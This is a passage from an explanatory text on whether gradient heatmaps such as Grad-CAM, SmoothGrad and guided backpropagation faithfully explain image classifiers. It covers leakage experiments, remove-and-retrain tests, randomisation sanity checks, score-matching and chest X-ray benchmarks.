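Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified problem. In its smallest version, an image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign is the class. The other nine are zero, so the last five never carry evidence about the class. The network has one layer of ReLU units and is infinitely wide, which makes the mathematics easier.

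The proof starts from an earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach, which says that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a "max-margin" classifier. Within a fixed limit on the size of its weights, this classifier makes the support for the correct class as strong as possible on the image where that support is weakest.

To see how this favours leakage, suppose the squares of a unit's five weights must add up to 1. A unit with all its weight on one position responds with a strength of 1, but only to a fifth of the images, so its average response is 0.2. A unit that shares its weight equally across the positions has a weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45, at each one and responds with that strength to every image, so its average response is more than twice as high.

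The proof makes this argument exact, including the units' biases. If a unit has unequal weights, replacing the largest and the smallest by their average keeps it within the budget without making it less useful. Equal weights are therefore best. Up to a constant factor, the resulting network computes

score = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

The score depends on the first five inputs only through their sum, so its derivative is the same for all five, wherever the 1 is. The derivative is zero for the last five inputs. So the gradient correctly separates inputs that can hold evidence from inputs that never do, but it cannot show which input holds the evidence in this image.

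The general theorem replaces the single numbers with blocks of numbers and allows a little noise. It proves that one max-margin classifier behaves this way, but not that all of them do. In an experiment, however, an ordinary network with 10,000 units gave equal gradients to all five positions.

Gradient × Input would solve the difficulty in this simplified problem because four of the five inputs are zero. It would not work in BlockMNIST, where the other half of the image contains a square instead of blank space.

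### What adversarial training changes

An adversarially trained network of the same design marked only the position that held the evidence. Shah and colleagues conjecture that such a network has separate units for each position, and that each unit stays off until its input is clearly different from zero:

score = sum over the five positions of [ ReLU(3·xi − 1) − ReLU(−3·xi − 1) ]

The two formulas give the same score for an unaltered image, but differ in their gradients and in how they respond to an attack that lowers every input by 0.35:

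| | Shared units | Separate units |
|---|---|---|
| Score at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient for the five positions | Equal everywhere | (0, 3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Score after the attack | −1.5 | 0.75 |

With shared units, five small changes add up to 1.75 and reverse the sign of the sum. If the units are separate, most of the changes have little effect because they barely reach the level that switches a unit on. The derivative at an empty position is then zero, so the gradient marks only the 1.

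Shah and colleagues could not prove that adversarial training leads to this network. They propose the formula for attacks of nearly 0.5 per input, but it cannot be right at that size because, with five positions, the score already changes sign when the attack exceeds 0.4. A higher threshold for switching on would fix this without changing which position the gradient marks. Researchers have several theories about how far the explanation applies to photographs.

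### Remove and retrain

On real photographs, where we don't know which pixels matter, the erasure test can't separate the loss of information from the side effects of erasing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

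Their test, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If the heatmaps found the useful pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed, each averaged over five networks:

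| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| By an edge filter that ignores the network | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Average of 15 squared gradients from noisy copies | 11.09% |

Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than removing those with the largest gradients. This is partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the derivatives with their signs, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives counted as least important. Such pixels can be strong evidence for the class, as in the earlier example of the black stroke of the digit "1". When Hooker and colleagues ranked by absolute value instead, the gradient did slightly better than random selection.

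### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues ranked by size from the start and adapted the test to their assumption. Instead of asking only how much the top pixels matter, they compared them with the bottom ones:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

Both terms are accuracies of networks retrained on images with all the other pixels blacked out. The result is positive if large derivatives mark the more useful pixels. A random ranking gives zero on average.

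They applied DiffROAR to four data sets: SVHN (house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes).

| Data set | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
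| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected | About as good as random for most k | Positive for every k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

So on both collections of photographs, the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. For three other network designs at k = 20%, DiffROAR was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with ordinary training and about 15 with adversarial training. Raising the limit ε in adversarial training increased DiffROAR on all four data sets.

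A function common to all classes can distort score gradients, as noted earlier, but this does not explain the negative values. Shah and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 with gradients of the training error, which such a function cannot affect, and the ordinary networks again had negative values for k below 30%.

### A different network

Although retraining solves one problem, the accuracy it yields is that of a new network, not the one that produced the heatmaps. If two parts of an image carry the same information, the original network may rely on one while the new network uses the other. ROAR would then count a correct heatmap as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points, and Shah and colleagues say the major limitation of their own test is the assumption that the old and new networks learn the same features.

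They also ran DiffROAR without retraining. Ordinary and robust ResNets differed as before, but both kinds of fully connected network now had positive values. The ResNet result therefore doesn't depend entirely on retraining, although without it the damaged images could again be a cause.

The shape of the removed area also affects ROAR scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice used any information about a network, yet the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR.

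Blurring a heatmap has a similar effect because it joins scattered pixels into patches. It cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This casts doubt on the most impressive result in the ImageNet table, which came from averaging squared gradients. Hooker and colleagues noticed that this method tended to remove whole objects, so some of its success may come from removing pixels in large pieces.

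Song and colleagues did not examine DiffROAR, but it could have the same problem, since the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels of one heatmap can form different shapes. If an ordinary network's largest derivatives cluster together while its smallest are spread across the image, the scattered pixels may simply give a better overall view of it.

### Masks that reveal the class

A retrained network can also learn from where the pixels are missing. If a heatmap marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 0, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 0, and the retrained network can use that shape to identify the digit.

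Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how accurately a network can classify images from the shape of a mask alone. They turned heatmaps of CIFAR-10 photographs into black and white masks and trained a network on only the masks. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

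This leak also made the tests disagree. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). The correlation rose to 0.61 when they filled the holes with noisy averages of neighbouring pixels, which are harder to recognise.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, trace a related problem, label leakage, to the choice of class. Most methods, including Grad-CAM, explain one class at a time and rank evidence against that class low. In the paper's example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the patient's chance of readmission given the full note is 55%. If an explanation for "readmission" leaves out "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

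They prove that if the explanation uses the *true* class, the selected features can predict that class better than all the features can. An explanation of the *predicted* class, such as the gradients in DiffROAR, can't do this on average, because the prediction is computed from the features. It can still make the predicted class look too likely for particular inputs. When a network is retrained on masked images, the positions of the missing pixels can also reveal the original network's prediction, even if the visible pixels contain little information.

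DiffROAR may therefore overstate the advantage of robust networks. If their largest derivatives trace the outline of an object, a new network could recognise the outline from the mask. Subtracting the result for the bottom pixels removes this effect only where both masks carry the same amount of information, as they do at k = 50%, where one is the exact reverse of the other. Shah and colleagues found the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of black, but a network can learn to recognise noise too.

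Jethani and colleagues recommend training a single network on randomly masked images and using it to evaluate every explanation method. Because the masks are random, the network cannot learn what any one method's masks look like.

None of these objections affects the BlockMNIST experiment, which requires no retraining. The experiment still shows that a gradient can mark an area without evidence, and that robust networks behave differently on that data set. The negative values on photographs are much weaker evidence, because they depend on the choice of pixels, their arrangement and the new network.

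### Later tests with known evidence

Adversarial training may not always help, even on BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients also stopped marking the square in their robust networks. But *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) applied the same method to an adversarially trained network and still found leakage. Both results can be correct, because adversarial training can differ in many settings, including the size and type of the permitted changes.

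In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. They trained 25 networks on each of three versions of the data. In the first, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in the third, it was absent.

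The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture with probability 0.92 on similar test data, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. A good explanation method should therefore have marked the watermark much more strongly in these networks than in the others.

Clark and colleagues compared the average attribution inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture. For all five methods they tested, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced heatmaps that marked them, and the heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge filter.

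The five methods included Integrated Gradients but not plain gradients or Grad-CAM. Some of the marks on the watermark may also be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark evidently affected their scores. But networks trained with a watermark on half of the pictures in each class did hardly any worse, and their heatmaps marked it too.

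In Birchfield's experiment, by contrast, the heatmaps peaked on the white square only for the network that had learned to use it. But the square had few edges and sat in a corner away from the object, and he recorded only the peak. A watermark of fine lines across the picture is a harder case, and probably more like the labels and markings in real photographs.

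## Why gradient heatmaps are often good on photographs

Despite these failures, gradient heatmaps of ordinary photographs often mark the object a person would point to. That makes them plausible, but there is less evidence that they are faithful. In the earlier tests, Grad-CAM often located the right object, but its maps agreed only weakly with the effects of covering parts of the picture. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the maps look so good, and some have little to do with how a network reaches its answer.

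### Edges without training

A convolutional layer keeps its results in the same arrangement as the image, so a derivative that passes back through a filter lands on the patch that the filter covered. This alone can make a heatmap trace the outlines in a picture. Take a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which has an edge in the middle. A filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and a bias subtracts a further 0.5. The five results are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so after a ReLU only the unit at the edge is on. If the score is the sum of the units, its gradient is

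(0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0)

With other weights, the derivatives away from the edge might not be zero, but they would be constant within each flat stretch (except at the ends of the row) because all the units there are in the same state.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) make this argument for a network with a single three-by-three filter and suspect that something similar happens in deeper networks. They also show that the maps from some explanation methods look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the label "bird", but a viewer can't tell whether it reflects anything the network has learned.

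### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to find out. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the last layer back to the first, and computed new heatmaps as they went. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. If a method explains what the network has learned, its heatmaps should change a great deal once the learned weights are gone.

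In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on the shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
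| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up into separate patches |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues used in their studies with people, also hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass the tests but the two guided methods fail.

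Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test depends on how the maps are compared. Under structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps from the randomised Inception network stayed about as close to the original maps as guided backpropagation's did to theirs.

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients fall in between because both multiply by the input. Even if the gradient is random, the product still contains the picture. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) pasted black squares into half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect them, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. They then applied Rectified Gradient, whose last step also multiplies by the input. That step gave every pixel in the squares a value of exactly zero, although the squares were the only thing that mattered. When they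 left it out, the squares stood out.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show what features a convolutional network had learned. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every ReLU unit that is off. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal where it is negative, meaning that a higher output from the unit would lower the score. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, the map is clearer than the gradient and shows only pixels that provide positive evidence at every layer.

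A small calculation shows that the rule can do something other than select relevant evidence. Suppose a layer applies the filters (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) to two-pixel patches. Each filter has two units, one that adds its output to the score and one that subtracts it. The patch (1, 0) switches on the units with the filters (1, 2) and (1, −2).

The adding and subtracting copies cancel in the plain gradient, leaving (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the subtracting copies and returns (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. For the patch (0, 1), it returns (1, 2) + (−1, 2) = (0, 4), which is that patch at four times the brightness. The results are the same if we explain another class for which the adding and subtracting copies swap roles.

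In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove a general version. In a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of the class being explained. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise. The approximation needs many filters, but a realistic number is enough. For three-by-three filters on colour images, about a thousand bring the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to max pooling and deeper networks.

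The proof assumes random weights, so it does not apply directly to trained ones. But when Nie and colleagues applied the method to a trained VGG-16 and a picture of a tabby cat, the maps for several arbitrarily chosen classes looked almost the same, whereas the plain gradient changed greatly from class to class. In these examples, the method that produced the most attractive maps was therefore the least informative about the choice of class.

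### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result depends on the pictures. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one centred object. If an untrained network already responds to that object, and the trained network uses it, then even a perfectly faithful method should give similar maps for both.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something prominent. In one, each image joined two small photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. In the examples they show, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked the espresso and left out the baboon. With an untrained network, both methods marked both photographs.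 Similar tasks with handwritten digits and added shapes gave the same result, so both methods pass this version of the test.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. On ordinary photographs, however, a user who saw only the method's map still could not tell a trained network from an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

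*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the test favors noisy maps. A method scores well when its maps change, and two maps of unrelated random noise have almost no structural similarity, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may account for part of their success on the test.

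Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when the last layers are randomised, because the earlier layers stay intact and a region with large activations there will probably still influence the output. Suppose two equally large groups of activations, one five times as strong as the other, feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group raises the unit's input, the weak group raises it by more in only about 6% of cases. In networks like ResNet, "skip connections" also carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should not have changed completely.

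Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. However, blurring removes edges and texture, which are also what a heatmap emphasises when it redraws the image, so the test may favour guided backpropagation for reasons unrelated to the particular network. Binder and colleagues concede that altered images are unrealistic inputs. They accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check that a map depends on the weights, but not as a way to rank methods.

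Researchers still use the randomisation test in that role. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, applied it to a network with only 298,470 weights that recognises 38 hand signs. After they randomised the classifier and the last stage of the network, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, report the same for a similar network that identifies plant diseases, though two of the three researchers also carried out the first study. Both studies show pictures of the maps but don't measure how similar they were before and after randomisation. The test was also easy to pass, because Grad-CAM took its feature maps from the randomised stage. Random feature maps would have changed the heatmap even if the gradients had contributed nothing.

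The sign-language study also computed Grad-CAM maps at each of the network's four stages. At the first stage, the map followed every contour, including those in the background. At the second it began to separate the hand from its surroundings, at the third it had peaks on individual fingers, and at the fourth it formed a single patch over the hand. The early layers of this network thus act like the edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues warned about, but Grad-CAM normally uses the last layers. A pixel-removal test suggests that the final maps were also reasonably faithful. When Ahmed and Syfullah blurred pixels step by step in Grad-CAM's order, the probability of the predicted class averaged 0.081 over the process, compared with 0.211 for a random order.

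### Why pixel gradients are noisy

A plain gradient map of a photograph usually looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. There are three common hypotheses about the cause:

- **The noise is real.** The network's decision does depend on scattered pixels.
- **The derivatives fluctuate.** ReLU units switch on and off as the image changes slightly, so the derivative at one exact image says little about its surroundings.
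- **The score saturates.** Important features have small derivatives, as in the camera example, so they don't stand out from the rest.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give evidence for the second in *SmoothGrad*. They added faint noise to a photograph in small steps and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives changed sharply.

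Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) · sum of the gradients at n noisy copies of the image

Averaging the derivative over noisy copies of the input helps when a score has a small, rapid oscillation, such as x + 0.001·sin(1000·x). The derivative of this score swings between 0 and 2. Averaged over 50 copies with enough noise, it comes out close to 1, the curve's overall slope, with a typical error of about 0.1.

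As the number of noisy copies grows, the average of their gradients approaches the gradient of their average score. A SmoothGrad map is therefore faithful to a smoothed version of the network, which may not resemble the real one. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best and that more than 50 copies brought little improvement. On 200 photographs, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, but they had no measure of faithfulness. On BlockMNIST, SmoothGrad still marked the half of the image without the digit, so tidier maps can also highlight irrelevant regions.

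Kim, Seo and colleagues, who also proposed Rectified Gradient, tested the first hypothesis in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019). They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the altered images. The patch contained no information about the class, and accuracy was not much lower than before, but the gradient maps were not blank in that corner. They concluded that gradient maps can be misleading.

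This conclusion holds if the map is supposed to show what is useful for the task. But a non-zero derivative still describes the network correctly, because the network's score does respond slightly to pixels that are irrelevant to the task. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLU units along with the relevant ones instead of being filtered out. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves open whether *all* the noise comes from such features.

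### Why Grad-CAM looks clean

Grad-CAM avoids much of the noise by stopping at a late layer, which skips most of the steps back to the pixels. When Kim and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through Inception v4, the background had relatively small derivatives in the late layers. The noise then grew from layer to layer towards the pixels, because each step multiplies the derivatives again.

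Grad-CAM also reduces any noise in the gradient by averaging the derivatives across each feature map. A 14 by 14 map has 196 derivatives, and if their errors were independent, averaging them would shrink the error by a factor of 14. Interpolation then smooths the enlarged heatmap. In a network that ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, all the derivatives in a map are equal, so there is no noise to remove.

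In such a network, the shapes in the heatmap come entirely from the activations, and the gradients only set how much each feature map contributes. This is a large part of why Grad-CAM maps look like objects. By the last layer, many feature maps respond to object parts, so any mixture of them tends to be brightest on something recognisable. The weights still matter, since Grad-CAM scored far higher than a map with random weights in Cai's comparison.

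Averaging can also make a map less faithful, as it did for the VGG network that could not see the bottom of its image.

### Scores as a model of what images look like

The plain gradient, which goes all the way back to the pixels, often highlights the object, and neither edges nor averaging explains why. This puzzle led Srinivas and Fleuret to suspect that the classifier's scores contain an implicit model of the images.

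A probability density over images assigns high values to images that are likely to occur and low values to unlikely ones. One can turn any classifier into such a model by defining

density of image x together with class i = exp(s_i(x)) / C

where s_i is the score for class i and C is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing the density for one class by the sum for all classes gives the softmax probability, so the definition agrees with the classifier's predictions. If all classes are equally common, the score is the logarithm of the density of images within the class, up to a constant. Its gradient then points towards images that are more typical of the class.

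If the implicit model is accurate, such a gradient can pick out an object. Suppose, for simplicity, that each pixel varies independently around an average value for the class, following a bell curve. The derivative of the log-density for a pixel is then

(average value − present value) / (standard deviation)²

Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.5, where the average for the class is 0.8. Across images of the class, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first pixel, which lies on the object, and 0.5 for the second, which lies in the background. Dividing the difference from the average by the variance gives a derivative of 0.3/0.01 = 30 for the object pixel and 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 for the background pixel. The object pixel would be 25 times as bright in the heatmap because its value varies less across images of the class.

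But a classifier can make perfect predictions with a bad implicit model, since its predictions depend only on the differences between the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore varied the quality of the implicit model and observed how the gradients changed.

### The score-matching experiment

The tool for this was score-matching, a technique for fitting a density by making the gradient of its logarithm match that of the true density. (The "score" in the name is the statisticians' word for this gradient.) The true density of photographs is unknown, but a mathematical identity makes it possible to do without it. Up to a constant, the mismatch equals the average over the training images of

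sum of the second derivatives of s_i(x) + ½ · (length of the gradient of s_i(x))²

The first term is low if the class score has a peak at each real image, so that adding a little noise in any direction lowers the score. The second term is low if the gradient is small. Computing the second derivatives exactly would take too much computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated their sum by adding a little noise to the image and measuring the average change in the score.

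They trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training. The second added the score-matching expression as a penalty, and the third penalised only the length of the gradient. The fourth, "anti-score-matching", pushed the second derivatives up to make the implicit model worse.

To test the implicit models, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random images and changed them step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. They then checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the class in the resulting images.

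| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Short gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Those from the networks trained with score-matching or short gradients showed the objects more clearly than those from the ordinary network, and those from the anti-score-matched network were the noisiest. In an erasure test, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels that had the smallest derivatives to the image's average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. The score-matched and short-gradient networks kept the most accuracy, and the anti-score-matched network kept the least. The same held on CIFAR-10.

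Score-matching does not have to lower accuracy by almost six points. Srinivas and Fleuret also tried 20 combinations of settings for it. One reached 75.37% accuracy, and 85.64% of its generated images were recognised, a higher share than for any network in the table. Another reached 71.37% accuracy, but only 40.72% of its generated images were recognised, well below the share for ordinary training, so adding the penalty does not reliably improve the implicit model.

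The experiment shows that training can make gradient maps better or worse while accuracy stays in a similar range. It explains less convincingly why *ordinary* networks have good maps. The ordinary network's implicit model assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, a serious error for a model of photographs. In the main comparison, the best results for generated images came from penalising long gradients, without trying to model the data. Srinivas and Fleuret did not expect this and do not explain it. They also do not explain why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model, though they suggest that the usual training algorithm may itself tend to produce short gradients.

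Srinivas and Fleuret also ran an erasure test that bears on faithfulness. They used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to erase, but measured the accuracy of the ordinary network each time. By this measure, the gradients of the score-matched and short-gradient networks "explained" the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. But a map computed from a different network can hardly describe the ordinary network more directly than its own gradients do. Probably any map that separates objects from backgrounds scores well on this test, since erasing background pixels does little harm to accuracy. The better maps contained more information about photographs, and this helped with any network that relies on objects.

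### Changes that never occur in photographs

Two related accounts use geometry instead of density. Realistic photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and researchers call this part the data manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look meaningful to people when a network is less sensitive to changes that lead off the manifold than to changes along it. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that an explanation looks more meaningful the more closely it follows the manifold.

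In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, the score x1 + 100·(x1 − x2) has the gradient (101, −100). If the two pixels are always equal in real photographs, the manifold is the line x1 = x2, and the large derivatives describe a change that never occurs. The score 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 gives the same value as the first score for every real photograph, but its gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which points along the manifold and would look smooth in a heatmap.

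These two functions are equally accurate on real photographs, but a penalty on long gradients favours the second, because the squared length of its gradient is 0.5, compared with 20,201 for the first. This may be why the short-gradient network had such good maps without modelling the data. It would also help explain why Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps from networks trained on noisy images, and why adversarial training cleaned up the gradients on BlockMNIST. Both kinds of training make a network less sensitive to changes that real images don't contain.

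### One recognisable object

The remaining reason is that the evidence for a class such as "espresso" is usually in one compact object, which a person recognises at a glance. A map that highlights the object looks right to that person. It is often roughly faithful too, because the network usually relies on the object, even if the map highlights it only because objects have strong edges or large activations. The same map would look just as convincing if the network relied on something else.

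Mandal and colleagues photographed diseased leaves against a uniform background, which makes it hard for a map to look wrong. Their Grad-CAM maps always peaked on the leaf. But the maps did worse than a random order when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, a test in which lower confidence is better. The network's average confidence was 0.34 to 0.36 for Grad-CAM and a closely related method, compared with 0.225 for a random order. They explain that the evidence is spread over the whole leaf, so removing one compact area leaves most of it in place, while random removal damages it everywhere. Restoring the highest-ranked pixels first raised confidence slightly faster than a random order (0.93 against 0.90). The hand signs were a better test of location, because the hand took up a small part of a cluttered picture.

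Tables of numbers have none of these advantages. A bank's record of a loan applicant might list age, income, debts and years in the current job. The columns could be in any order, so there are no neighbouring values to average and no outlines to trace. The columns also have different units, which affect the sizes of the derivatives. And if an explanation gives income twice the weight of age, the applicant can't see whether that is right the way a viewer can see whether a bright patch covers a cat.

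That makes explanations of tables less persuasive but not necessarily less faithful. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, plain gradients could do better on simple tables than on images.

### How far each reason goes

The architecture probably explains most of how a Grad-CAM heatmap looks. The late feature maps supply the shapes, and averaging and interpolation keep them smooth. Training determines which parts of objects the feature maps respond to and how the network weighs those maps for each class.

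The architecture explains why plain gradients show outlines, but not why they differ between networks of the same design. The score-matching experiment shows that training can produce such differences. The simplest explanation that covers score-matching, short gradients and training with noise is that the network becomes less sensitive to unrealistic changes in the image. How much this happens in ordinary training is still unknown.

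People probably trust either kind of map mostly because of the subject matter of the photographs, which makes success easy to recognise but also hides failures. The picture of the espresso and the baboon is a useful exception. It contained two prominent objects, so a map could not succeed just by marking an object, and the plain gradient still marked the right one.

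## Heatmaps on X-rays and breast scans

A misplaced heatmap is harder to spot on a chest X-ray than on a photo of a cat, because the doctor may not know whether there is anything to find. It can draw the doctor's attention to a harmless shadow or away from a tumour. Medical images do have an advantage for research, because radiologists can outline the disease and researchers can compare the heatmaps with those outlines.

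### Grad-CAM and the radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021, final version 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues made this comparison for ten findings on chest X-rays, including enlarged hearts, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images. A separate group then outlined the same findings to show how closely radiologists agree with one another.

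They used two measures, intersection over union and hit rate. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so two equal squares that overlap by half score one third. The hit rate is the share of images in which the brightest point of the heatmap, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, falls inside the outline.

Grad-CAM generally produced the best-placed heatmaps of the seven methods. But on images where the network had recognised the finding, Grad-CAM's overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate (how often the map's brightest point fell on the finding) was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Heatmaps could be badly placed even when the network's predictions were accurate. For support devices, the network's AUC was 0.969, meaning it had a 96.9% chance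 of scoring a random image with a device higher than a random image without one, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Overlap was worst for small, elongated and irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the heatmap's coarse grid is the cause. Software stretches its 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 140 pixels wide.

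The radiologists also matched the reference outlines imperfectly. Their average overlap was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than theirs. Its hit rate was never significantly higher than theirs, so the higher overlap may only mean that a broad blob scores well when a finding has no clear border.

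### Eleven networks of different sizes

Larger networks often predict better. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether they also produce better-placed heatmaps, using two collections of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. One X-ray collection shows lungs infected with COVID-19 or other diseases, and the other shows pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

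They trained ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and DenseNets with 121 to 201, and fine-tuned two vision transformers. They also included a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 that had already learned from other images, which made eleven networks with 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. For each they computed five kinds of map:

- plain gradients
- Integrated Gradients
- GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and a noisy copy of the image
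- Grad-CAM
- feature permutation, which swaps a 16-by-16-pixel patch between images and measures how the result changes

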